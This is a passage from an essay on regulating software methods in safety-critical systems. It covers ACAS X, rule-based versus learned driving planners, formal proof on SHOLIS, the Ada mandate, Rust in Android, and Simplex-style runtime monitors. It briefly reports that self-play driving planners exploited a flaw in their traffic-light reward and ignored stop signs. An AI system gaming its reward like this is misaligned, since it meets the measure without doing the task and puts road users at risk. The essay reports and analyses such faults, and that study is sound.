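ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated from a model and a cost function written by people. It is neither a set of written rules nor a neural network, and a regulator choosing between "rules" and "machine learning" could easily overlook it. A law that required human-readable logic would probably exclude it, since no one can read a table with millions of entries as a set of reasons. A ban on neural networks would allow it, but would stop developers from compressing the table into networks, as the developers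 of ACAS Xu explored. Reviewers can also examine how many unnecessary alerts the designers of ACAS X would accept to prevent one collision, a trade-off that was hidden in the old rules.

### Written rules that out-drove learned planners

Written rules have planned cars' paths much better than many researchers expected. The 2023 challenge for nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, gave each planner three scores from 0 to 100. Two measured how well the planner drove, one among cars that replayed their recorded movements and the other among cars that reacted to it. The third measured how closely the planner predicted what a human driver had done.

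Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe the winner among 25 teams. It starts from a car-following formula published in 2000:

acceleration = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*δ*</sup> − (*s*\*/*s*)<sup>2</sup>]

The car's speed is *v*, its target speed is *v*<sub>0</sub>, the gap to the vehicle ahead is *s* and the desired gap is *s*\*. On an empty road the car accelerates at up to *a*, and it eases off as it nears the target speed or gets too close to the vehicle ahead. The exponent *δ* controls how late it eases off.

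The planner applies the formula with five target speeds and three positions in the lane, which gives 15 possible paths. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current velocity, and scores it for safety, progress and comfort. It takes the best-scoring path, but brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

The winner scored 93 on both driving tests and 83 on prediction, for an average of 90. The runner-up averaged 87, and a learned planner supplied by the organisers averaged 75. The winning entry included a neural network, but it adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car never used that part for steering, so the network raised the prediction score without changing the driving. On Val14, a public set of 1,118 similar scenarios, the rules alone scored 92 and 93 for driving, while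 the best purely learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73.

Some features of the test favoured the rule-based planner. It received a detailed map and perfect information about surrounding objects. It scored its paths with a formula much like the challenge's scoring, and the cars that reacted to it used the same car-following formula as the planner. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that the planner never changes lanes.

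In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the simple traffic mattered by replacing it with cars controlled by learned models, which behave more like human drivers. On a set of difficult scenarios, the rule-based planner's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while a learned planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On randomly selected scenarios, the rule-based planner stayed slightly ahead, at 90.6 against 88.5.

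Newer planners have changed the ranking again. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network trained entirely by trial and error in simulated traffic, without examples of human driving. The table compares this network with two rule-based planners and with Le Large and colleagues' combination of rules and learning. InterPlan is a harder test with construction sites, crashed cars and pedestrians who step into the road.

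| Planner | Method | Val14, reacting traffic | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 winner's rules | Written rules | 92.1 | 42 |
| Extended version with 60 possible paths | Written rules | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| Le Large and colleagues | Rules and learning | 94.2 | 54.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Learning | 94.2 | 70.9 |

The learned planner's lead on InterPlan is large, but Wu and colleagues had trained it on artificial scenes with construction cones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, so the test resembled its training. Training by trial and error can also produce faults that may not show up in a benchmark score. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes planners trained for the streets of Tartu in Estonia that ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward for behaviour at traffic lights and relied too much on other cars to make way. A few written rules might have prevented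 the first fault.

All these planners had perfect information about the objects around them. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested planners without that information by replacing only the planner in UniAD, a learned system that drives from camera images. Nine of sixteen textbook planners drove better than the original. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's own. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner did so in 13. The textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered towards it, because it relied on forecasts that did not include the turn. A newer learned system scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

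A regulator who consulted the best available benchmark in 2023 could have concluded that written rules were the safer way to plan a path. Three years later, the same benchmark would have supported the opposite conclusion. Requiring learned planners now would be as premature as requiring written rules would have been in 2023, because Look improved a learned system by removing its planner. The low scores in his experiment also show that the tested systems are far from driving safely, whichever planner they use.

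### The cost of waiting and the cost of going early

If excluding a method delays a safer machine, people die whom that machine would have saved. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND estimated this loss for automated cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy that admits the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Because nobody knew how the technology would develop, they ran the comparison for many possible futures, varying such things as how much people drive, how quickly they adopt automated cars and how fast those cars improve.

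Admitting the cars early saved more lives in nearly all of these futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In some cases it saved hundreds of thousands more lives, and more than half a million more over the long term.

A simplified calculation shows where such large numbers come from. If *D* people die on the roads each year, automated cars drive a share *m* of all miles, and their death rate is lower by a fraction *f*, the cars save *D* × *m* × *f* lives a year. The United States had about 37,000 road deaths a year when Kalra and Groves did their work. Cars that are 10% safer and drive 10% of the miles would save 370 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive half the miles would save 16,650. Reaching the second situation a year earlier would therefore save as many lives as 45 years of the first.

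The case for going early depends mostly on whether it speeds up later improvement and adoption. It may, because developers learn from driving on real roads. But if early crashes made people distrust the cars and delayed widespread use by a year, the same arithmetic would count against going early. Cruise's history provides some evidence. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. But Waymo kept expanding, so Cruise's failure did not end public use of the technology.

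Kalra and Groves compared safety thresholds, not programming methods, so their model applies to a ban on learned software only if developers would need longer to reach the same safety without such software. That seems very likely for driverless taxis, since no company has a fleet without learned perception. Waymo's published rates imply about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The delay is much less certain for a car's planner, because written rules are still competitive. A ban on learned planners alone might cause little or no delay.

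The model also does not justify admitting a system that is more dangerous than what it replaces. The National Academies warn that machine learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks, and that developers have already put systems into public use without ensuring that they are safe. Their main finding is that the machine learning and safety engineering communities must reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures. A regulator can respond by requiring evidence before release and starting with a small fleet, without banning machine learning.

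A method adopted early can also become hard to replace once everyone uses it. Pilots train for TCAS's instructions, and two aircraft on a collision course must agree which will climb, so ACAS X has to use the same alerts and coordinate with the older system. Holland and colleagues add that TCAS's rules depend closely on one type of sensor, which makes it difficult to use satellite navigation. The programme developing ACAS X required it to do at least as well as TCAS on every performance measure, and left the designers free to abandon the old rules.

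## What happened when a software method was required

Governments told developers how to write critical software long before machine learning was a serious option. Britain's Ministry of Defence once required mathematical proof for its most dangerous systems, and the US Department of Defense required a programming language called Ada. Both later withdrew these rules, although there is fairly good evidence that the methods reduced errors. More recently, US agencies have recommended languages that prevent a common kind of security flaw, but have not required them.

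### Britain's requirement for proof

In April 1989 the defence minister Tim Sainsbury told Parliament that the Ministry of Defence had begun its own standard for safety-related software because no adequate one existed (Hansard, 1989). The international work that led to IEC 61508 started later. When Sainsbury was asked whether the standard would require formal methods, such as formal verification, he left the question to consultation.

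The draft caused a public argument among software engineers, as *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* recounts. The Ministry nevertheless issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55 in 1991, with a companion, 00-56, on hazard analysis. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, observed that 00-55 mandated formal methods across a large and influential British industry.

*Industrial Experience with SPARK* (Chapman, 2000) lists what 00-55 required. Developers had to specify the system's behaviour formally and prove properties of both the specification and the code. They also had to analyse how information moved through the program and how much time and memory it used. An independent team had to verify the work, and the supplier had to run formal systems for managing safety and quality. The standard therefore set rules for both development methods and management.

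Suppliers complained that this much formality was unrealistic, and for some years probably few of them attempted all of it. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues (2000) say they believe the first project completed to the 1991 standard was SHOLIS, which began in 1993. Defence standards apply through contracts, so a project's contract could set how much of the standard a supplier had to follow.

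### What proof and testing found on SHOLIS

SHOLIS advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with the limits for that helicopter and operation, and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. It must not sound the alarm when conditions are within the limits, because a false alarm could prevent an aircraft from landing safely.

Engineers at Praxis Critical Systems wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the program in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada with tools for proving properties of code. They completed roughly 150 proofs about the specification and design, which filled some 500 pages, and about 9,000 smaller ones about the code. An automated tool completed 6,800 of the code proofs. The project took 19 person-years and produced about 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements, not counting the notes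 the proof tools needed.

An earlier paper by King and colleagues, *The Value of Verification* (1999), gives the share of faults each phase found and the share of the project's effort it took. The last column below divides the first share by the second, scaled so that the value for unit testing, which checks small pieces of code separately, is 1.

| Checking phase | Faults found | Effort | Faults per unit of effort |
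|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Z | 16% | 2.5% | 10 |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% | 2.1 |
| Unit testing | 16% | 25% | 1 |
| Integration testing | 1% | 1% | 1.6 |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 3.5 |
| Acceptance testing | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.5 |

Engineers found most of the remaining faults while designing and writing the program. The Z proofs took about six person-months and found as many faults as unit testing, which took nearly five person-years. These fault counts include every error that required a change, even a clerical one. The 2000 paper counts only the 330 faults that could have affected the finished system, and it still ranks the Z proofs as by far the most efficient phase.

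The ranking is somewhat biased towards the Z proofs, because they came first, when there were more faults left to find. Another comparison largely avoids this problem. After the developers and the independent team had both reviewed the specification, two engineers worked on the proofs while the independent team studied the same specification to write test cases. With similar effort, the proof work found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four.

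King and colleagues classified many of the 50 faults. In 11 of them, the specification contradicted itself, for instance by giving two conflicting instructions for the same situation. Seven were missing cases, such as a combination of inputs the specification didn't cover. In another six, the mathematics was consistent but described the wrong behaviour, and the engineers noticed only because they had to understand each statement exactly to prove anything about it.

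The code proofs mostly revealed rare conditions that might have made the program fail while running, such as a number growing too large to store. They also exposed one serious bug, a path through the program that broke a condition on which its safety proofs relied. A developer confirmed the bug by pressing a few buttons on the test equipment, which put the system into a state that should have been impossible.

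Testing found faults that the proofs could not. System validation, which tests the complete product, often showed that the requirements were wrong or that the engineers had translated them into Z incorrectly. Unit testing found errors in two small but critical calculations, which the proofs had missed because the proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding. A supplier that followed only the mathematical requirements of 00-55 would have missed both kinds of fault.

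The evidence from SHOLIS is limited because it was a commercial project with no comparison group, and its own developers analysed the results. They did not assess how severe the faults were, and the figures cover development, not service at sea. The program ran as a single process on a single processor, and King and colleagues doubt that they could have proved as much about a heavily distributed system. However, Ladkin points out in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* (2016) that formal techniques have improved since SHOLIS, so a similar project might now do better.

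Chapman describes another developer that chose SPARK to satisfy its regulatory requirements, but wrote and tested the code first and planned to convert it afterwards. The program's structure did not suit SPARK, so the engineers had to change code late in the project. The integrated system failed to meet its requirements, even though the plan included an approved method.

### From proof to a safety case, and part of the way back

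The Ministry released a new version of 00-56 in January 2005 and declared 00-55 obsolete that April. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) explains that the new version set goals instead of mandating processes, which gave suppliers more flexibility, especially when they used commercial off-the-shelf components. Few makers of commercial software had written a formal specification, and a defence ministry could not make them write one afterwards.

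The next version, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), requires a safety case containing a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument. Suppliers must use several different kinds of evidence, so that an error in one does not undermine the whole argument, and must supply more evidence for a riskier, more complex or less familiar system. They can propose to depart from any requirement, but must list each departure when bidding and explain why it is acceptable. The Ministry's safety official may agree only if the change harms neither the system's safety nor the evidence for it. Because this test concerns safety, it could also be used for exemptions from a rule about method.

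Suppliers could choose their own method, but it was unclear which would be enough. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes the detailed software guidance that researchers at York wrote for the 2007 version. But Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, reports that satisfactory guidance "proved elusive despite a number of attempts". Suppliers and others kept downloading the obsolete standard, which remained among the most popular in the Ministry's collection. The Ministry decided to reissue it for clarity and consistency.

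A 2015 Ministry of Defence bulletin describes the new 00-55 as requirements and guidance for making programmable parts safe, to complement 00-56. Britain therefore did not simply bring back the old rule. It moved from a method rule to a management rule, then added a software standard because the management rule was too general for suppliers to apply consistently.

### The Ada mandate

In the 1970s American military programmers were using hundreds of languages, which made software expensive to maintain and hard to reuse. The Department of Defense commissioned Ada as a common replacement. Safety was only part of the aim, but Ada does catch many mistakes that C lets through. For example, if the programmer has declared speed and distance as different types, Ada won't allow a speed to be passed to a function that expects a distance.

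By the 1990s the policy required Ada for all new software. A 1990 appropriations act limited the requirement to cases where Ada was cost-effective and let a designated official grant exemptions. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, found that the policy had caused many conflicts and that the Department had applied it unevenly, according to the press release in Software Engineering News. Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* (1996) calls the mandate "longstanding" and "often unpopular".

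There is evidence that the language itself reduced defects. In 1995 Stephen Zeigler of Rational Software compared similar amounts of C and Ada in one company's products. Customers had found about 0.7 defects per thousand lines of C and 0.1 per thousand lines of Ada. Rational sold Ada tools, so it had an interest in the result, and the languages were not randomly assigned to tasks.

A second example is the C-130J transport aircraft, which has about 80% of its mission computer's core software written in SPARK. Chapman, whose company sells SPARK, says Lockheed reported fewer than a tenth of the faults normally expected in safety-critical software at that stage, and that it saved 80% of its budget for one expensive kind of testing. In one case, engineers spent about 30 person-days on a test rig without finding an error that the SPARK tools located in about an hour. Chapman also credits Lockheed's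 formal requirements and mature development process, so these figures do not isolate the effect of SPARK.

The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) recommended keeping the requirement only for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, and only if the Department spent about $15 million a year on Ada tools and training. The choice would apply to each subsystem separately, so a ship's combat system might use Ada to control weapons and commercial software to manage data.

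The Council gave three main reasons for keeping Ada in weapons. Ada was better for software that must be highly reliable and respond in time, and the Department already had skilled Ada programmers and a network of experienced contractors. The Department also had about 50 million lines of Ada, which it would have to rewrite or support without new investment if it dropped Ada. These advantages were real, but they came largely from years of requiring Ada. A mandate can therefore create some of the evidence that later supports keeping it.

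For office systems, logistics and medicine, however, the Council concluded that the Department should not require Ada. The Department could buy most of that software ready-made, and it was mostly written in C and C++. Writing the remaining parts in Ada would have made them harder to connect to the commercial products and to update when those products changed. Even if Ada programs contained fewer faults, buying a product could be cheaper and quicker than writing one.

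Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the policy, recommended that the Department adopt the Council's suggestions, Keller reported for *Military & Aerospace Electronics*. In April 1997 Paige went further and ended the Ada requirement for weapons too, leaving programme managers to choose a language on engineering grounds. A Rational executive told Keller that the change might help Ada, because many engineers resented it for being compulsory.

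### Memory-safe languages and Android

A memory-safe language prevents a program from reading or writing memory it should not touch. C and C++ leave much of this to the programmer, and a mistake can let an attacker take control of the machine. Rust, a newer language for similar work, catches many such mistakes before the program runs and others while it is running.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI advise against starting new product lines for critical infrastructure in C or C++ where a memory-safe alternative is readily available. Their January 2025 guidance gave makers of existing products until 1 January 2026 to publish a plan for reducing memory-safety flaws, except for products whose support would end before 2030. The guidance is voluntary, so missing the date was not illegal.

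Google voluntarily began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code in place. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, puts the share below 20% in 2025.

The number of memory-safety flaws fell too, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, so their falling share was not just due to other kinds of flaw becoming more common. Google says its work to make the older languages safer may also have contributed.

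Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In about five million lines of Rust, Google had found one potential vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. A rate based on one case is very uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% interval is only about 1.1 per million, roughly 900 times lower than the rate for the older code. The true difference may be smaller because researchers have had longer to find flaws in the old code, but it would still have to be very large to match the fall in Android's vulnerability totals.

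The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads image files, and Google fixed it before release. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" when they need operations that the language cannot check, such as controlling hardware. These blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Vander Stoep says that banning them would be unworkable, but that they receive extra scrutiny. Marking a block "unsafe" is a much narrower exemption than a waiver for a whole project, and a reviewer can find every use of it by searching the code.

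Rust did not slow Google's developers down, according to Vander Stoep's figures. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many of the developers work in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, although teams may have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it.

### Why these precedents say little about banning machine learning

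The figures for SHOLIS, Ada and Android measure the effects of using a method rather than of requiring it. Praxis had experienced mathematicians, and Google could train its programmers and decide where to start. A reluctant supplier under a legal duty might do much worse, like Chapman's developer who tried to convert finished code. To measure a mandate's effect, researchers would have to compare all the suppliers it covered, including those with exemptions, with similar suppliers it did not cover. The withdrawal of a mandate does not prove that the method failed, either. The growth of commercial software weakened the case for both 00-55 and the Ada policy, regardless of how proof and Ada affected safety.

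Choosing a programming language also differs from choosing between learned and hand-written behaviour. Engineers can write the same braking thresholds in C, Ada or Rust, and the car will brake at the same moment. A language requirement may add time and expense, but it rarely makes a task impossible, whereas a ban on learned software could make pedestrian detection impossible.

Memory-safe languages also remove a kind of fault that engineers can define exactly and a compiler can often detect, whereas requiring symbolic software removes no such category. The rule that let Boeing's MCAS depend on a single sensor would have been just as dangerous in Rust. The formal methods in 00-55 can expose more faults, including contradictions and missing cases, but they need a specification to work on. SHOLIS had one because its main task was to compare numbers with limits, but no specification that exact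 exists for a pedestrian detector.

However, a regulator could require memory-safe languages or formal proofs for the ordinary code around a neural network without restricting the network itself. If a car's camera software were written in Rust, a malformed image file would be much less likely to let an attacker take control of the software. But the network's parameters are data, so the compiler would accept them whether or not the car could recognise someone lying in the road.

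## Fixing the structure of a system instead of its algorithm

A regulator can also require a separate component that overrides the network's dangerous decisions, without changing the network itself. For the braking car, such a rule might read: "No command shall reach the brakes, throttle or steering unless a separately assured monitor has confirmed that the car can still stop safely afterwards." This is a method rule because it prescribes a component, but it doesn't exclude any technique. Developers could build the main controller from a neural network, written rules or both, and would need their strongest evidence only for the monitor.

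The computer scientist Lui Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two programs that sort a list, a verified slow one and an unverified fast one. Checking that a list is in order takes a single pass, which is much quicker than sorting it. The system therefore lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, change or delete any. If the result arrives on time and passes the check, the system uses it. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the final answer is correct however bad the fast program is.

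### The Simplex architecture

Moving machines are harder to protect, because engineers often cannot tell whether a command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture checks something easier, which is whether the machine could still be saved after carrying the command out. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has fully verified it. A backup controller is simple enough to verify. A monitor decides which of them is in charge, and each control cycle runs as follows:

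1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where the command could take the machine before the next check.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the backup takes over.
5. Once the danger has passed, the monitor returns control to the advanced controller.

The crucial difference is between a machine that has not yet broken a limit and one that can still avoid breaking it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup can keep the machine within its limits from that state onward.

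Suppose a learned controller is driving at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle *p* metres away, and the backup simply brakes at a rate *b*. The monitor checks every *T* seconds. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates at the car's maximum rate *a* until the next check. The monitor therefore lets the learned controller continue only if:

*p* > *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

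The first two terms give the distance the car covers before the next check, and the last gives its stopping distance from the higher speed. At 20 metres per second, with a check every 0.1 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s², the total is 2 + 0.01 + 25.5, or about 27.5 metres. The learned controller can therefore issue any command when the car is 30 metres from the obstacle, but at 27 metres the backup brakes.

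Engineers have used versions of this design for decades. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a simpler secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The advanced controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016 and dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It could do this without a theory of how pilots think because it only had to predict whether its own manoeuvre would still clear the terrain.

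### When the whole system is safe

A machine with an unverified advanced controller is safe if all of these conditions hold:

- The machine starts in a recoverable state.
- The monitor hands over control before any command can take the machine out of the recoverable states.
- The backup can keep the machine within its limits from every recoverable state.
- The monitor and backup have correct information about the machine and its surroundings, and an accurate model of how they can change.
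- The monitor and backup run on time in every cycle, and faults in other software cannot corrupt them.

The proof works like Prebet and colleagues' proof for their simple car. If the machine is recoverable now, it will be recoverable at the next check, and so on for the rest of the trip. Hobbs and colleagues point out that because the advanced controller does not appear in the proof, developers can change it without repeating the safety verification. This is a substantial advantage over test driving, where every update raises doubts about whether the miles driven on the old version are still evidence of safety.

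The last condition is easy to overlook. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee is lost if an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the backup. Even a verified backup cannot be relied on if it shares a computer with a neural network that can freeze the machine.

A verified backup is not always necessary. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) let an unverified backup controller propose an escape plan at each step that begins with the advanced controller's command. The monitor checks the whole plan before accepting it. If the plan is unsafe or arrives too late, the machine follows the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the machine starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe ones, neither controller can make it unsafe. In one simulation, neural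 networks flew 15 F-16s across a circle. Two collided when the networks flew alone, but with the monitor all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor can satisfy the theorem by rejecting every command and keeping a car parked. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the monitor and backup are as good as possible. In practice, engineers often underestimate how much the backup can handle, so the monitor intervenes more than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still identifies describing the states the backup can recover from as the main difficulty in designing a good switching rule.

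### Shielding a system that learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning poses a particular safety problem because the software learns partly by making mistakes. Developers can penalise a crash, but the software may have to crash many times before the penalty changes its behaviour. A shield prevents the software from trying dangerous actions.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training. They combine a formal safety specification with a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond to each action, and treat the result as a game between the system and its surroundings. They then find every state from which the system can keep meeting the specification indefinitely, even if the surroundings always respond in the worst way the model allows. During training and afterwards, the shield blocks any action that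 could lead out of those states. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice when it is unsafe.

In one experiment, a small neural network learned to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block. At each step the car moved three pixels and could turn at most 7.5 degrees, so it had to begin turning well before it reached a wall. The shield received a signal when a wall was less than 60 pixels away, and computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded learner never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which improved but was still crashing at the end of the experiment.

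The experiment shows that a shield can protect a learner without spoiling what it learns. But the shield calculated the distance to the walls from the simulator's record of the car's position, so it never had to recognise a wall in a camera image. Newer tools share this advantage. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model automatically for small grid worlds, where a learner must avoid lava or a pursuer. This works because a program already defines everything that can happen in the grid, but no such program exists for a street.

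### A safe following distance

On a road, the obstacle ahead is usually moving too. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules for this in 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from five pieces of common sense, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, and turn them into mathematics. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

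*d* = max(0, *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *ρa*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*))

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Minimum safe gap between the cars | To be calculated |
| *v* | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| *w* | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during its response time | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | Least braking by the rear car after its response time | 4 m/s² |
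| *B* | Greatest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² |

The formula covers the worst case within these limits. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up during its half-second response time and then brakes only gently. In that half second, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.125 metres to stop, while the front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The gap must therefore be 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres, or about two seconds' driving.

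Once the gap is too small, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least *b* after its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the one ahead, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this result with KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Prebet and colleagues used.

The proof does not determine which values to use. If regulators let a manufacturer assume its car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls from 40 metres to 13. If they require it to assume the car ahead could stop instantly, the gap grows to 65 metres. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane could then carry about 1,030 cars an hour at this speed, compared with 1,600 at the original gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine how much a driver may assume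 about everyone else.

RSS is designed to guarantee that a car will not cause a crash, but not that it will never be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if another car swerves into it, and the only way to rule that out is to stay off the motorway. The RSS rules apply to any kind of driving software, so a regulator could adopt its rule for following distance as an outcome rule and check compliance on the road without requiring a monitor.

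### A monitor that cannot see the danger

The formula depends on accurate measurements. If the front car is travelling at 18 metres per second but the sensors report 20, the true safe distance is about 45 metres, and a car that leaves 40 is too close. A larger margin can allow for an error of this size, but not for a front car that the detector misses.

A monitor for a pedestrian-braking system therefore has much of the problem it is meant to solve. Radar alone cannot show that someone is about to step off the kerb, so the monitor needs a learned detector, which puts an unverified component inside the verified part of the system.

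Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that developers can assess sensing separately, on recorded data, and combine at least two independent ways of detecting each object. They believe that about 100,000 hours of data could support a limit of one death per billion hours. If two detectors each fail dangerously once in about 32,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together only about once in a billion hours. But Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and two detectors may both have trouble with fog, darkness or a person lying in the road. Developers would therefore have to measure how often the detectors fail together, which again requires a great deal of testing.

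False information can also make a protective function dangerous, as it did with Boeing's MCAS. Auto GCAS's designers planned for this kind of fault. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS must not activate if a system it relies on has failed, and that the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch Auto GCAS off. Its requirements put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. One pilot expected that a single false activation would make pilots turn it off and lose its protection.

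### Machines that cannot simply stop

Simplex also needs a safe state to fall back to. One of Sha's examples of an unverifiable component is a patient who controls a morphine pump after surgery. The fallback there is easy, because the pump can withhold another dose. A ventilator has no equivalent, since stopping it may kill the patient. A drone can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft must keep flying. Mehmood and colleagues suggest having a group of such aircraft fly in circles that do not cross, which gives people time to intervene until the fuel runs out.

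A car can brake, but whether stopping is safe depends on where it stops. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, a number of Waymo cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, attributes the scale of the problem partly to remote staff who could not keep up with so many cars at once. Dozens of stationary cars can block a fire engine, so a fallback that is safe for one machine can be unsafe for a fleet. A proof about one car will not cover this risk.

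Some tasks also require the machine to approach the limit that the monitor enforces. Auto GCAS prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, so its designers had to stop it from activating during landings. Something else must therefore make the landing safe.

A rule that required a monitor in every autonomous system would be too broad. Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding one where a simple controller would be enough or where developers can exhaustively verify the main controller. A monitor adds parts that can fail, gives attackers another target and increases the evidence needed for certification. A sensible rule would exempt developers who can show that their system is equally safe without one. It would also require evidence about the monitor's sensors and its fallback, because including a monitor in a design does not by itself make the system safe.

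### Layered and end-to-end driving

Companies that build driverless cars disagree about how much explicit structure to keep. Tesla favours end-to-end learning, in which one neural network turns camera images into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended this choice in October 2025. He argued that separate modules for perception, prediction and planning lose information when they pass it to each other, and that engineers cannot write down all the small value judgements in driving. One of his examples was a car that must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane.

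In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a design much closer to Simplex. A learned driving model runs alongside a conventional driving system, and a safety evaluator switches to the conventional system when its confidence in the learned model is too low. The design Waymo described in December 2025 falls between Tesla's and Nvidia's. Waymo trains the parts of its driving model together, as Tesla does, but the model also produces an explicit description of objects and road features, and a separate layer in the car checks the planned path.

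These statements explain the companies' choices but do not measure how those choices affect safety. Waymo's record does not show this either, because its cars also differ from Tesla's in their sensors, maps and operating areas. Le Large and colleagues' simulations are closer to a fair test, and they support checking proposed paths, but only for planners with perfect information about the surrounding traffic.

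End-to-end driving could continue under a compulsory monitor. The network could still choose every manoeuvre, while a second, simpler set of sensors told the monitor about solid objects ahead. The dispute would then be about what the monitor enforces. A monitor that never let the car cross the centre line would forbid Elluswamy's sensible detour around the puddle, while one that checked only whether the car could still avoid a collision would allow the detour when the oncoming lane was empty. The case for a compulsory monitor is therefore strongest for physical limits that engineers can state exactly, and much weaker for good driving in general. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) similarly leaves performance and adaptability to the learned controller, and safety and stability to the monitor and a traditional backup.

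Lerch proposes that developers should hand-code any behaviour the law guarantees. This approach suits the backup better than the monitor's perception. TR 5469 also favours separation, since its lightest requirements apply to AI that cannot affect a safety function.

### Paying for hybrid systems instead of requiring them

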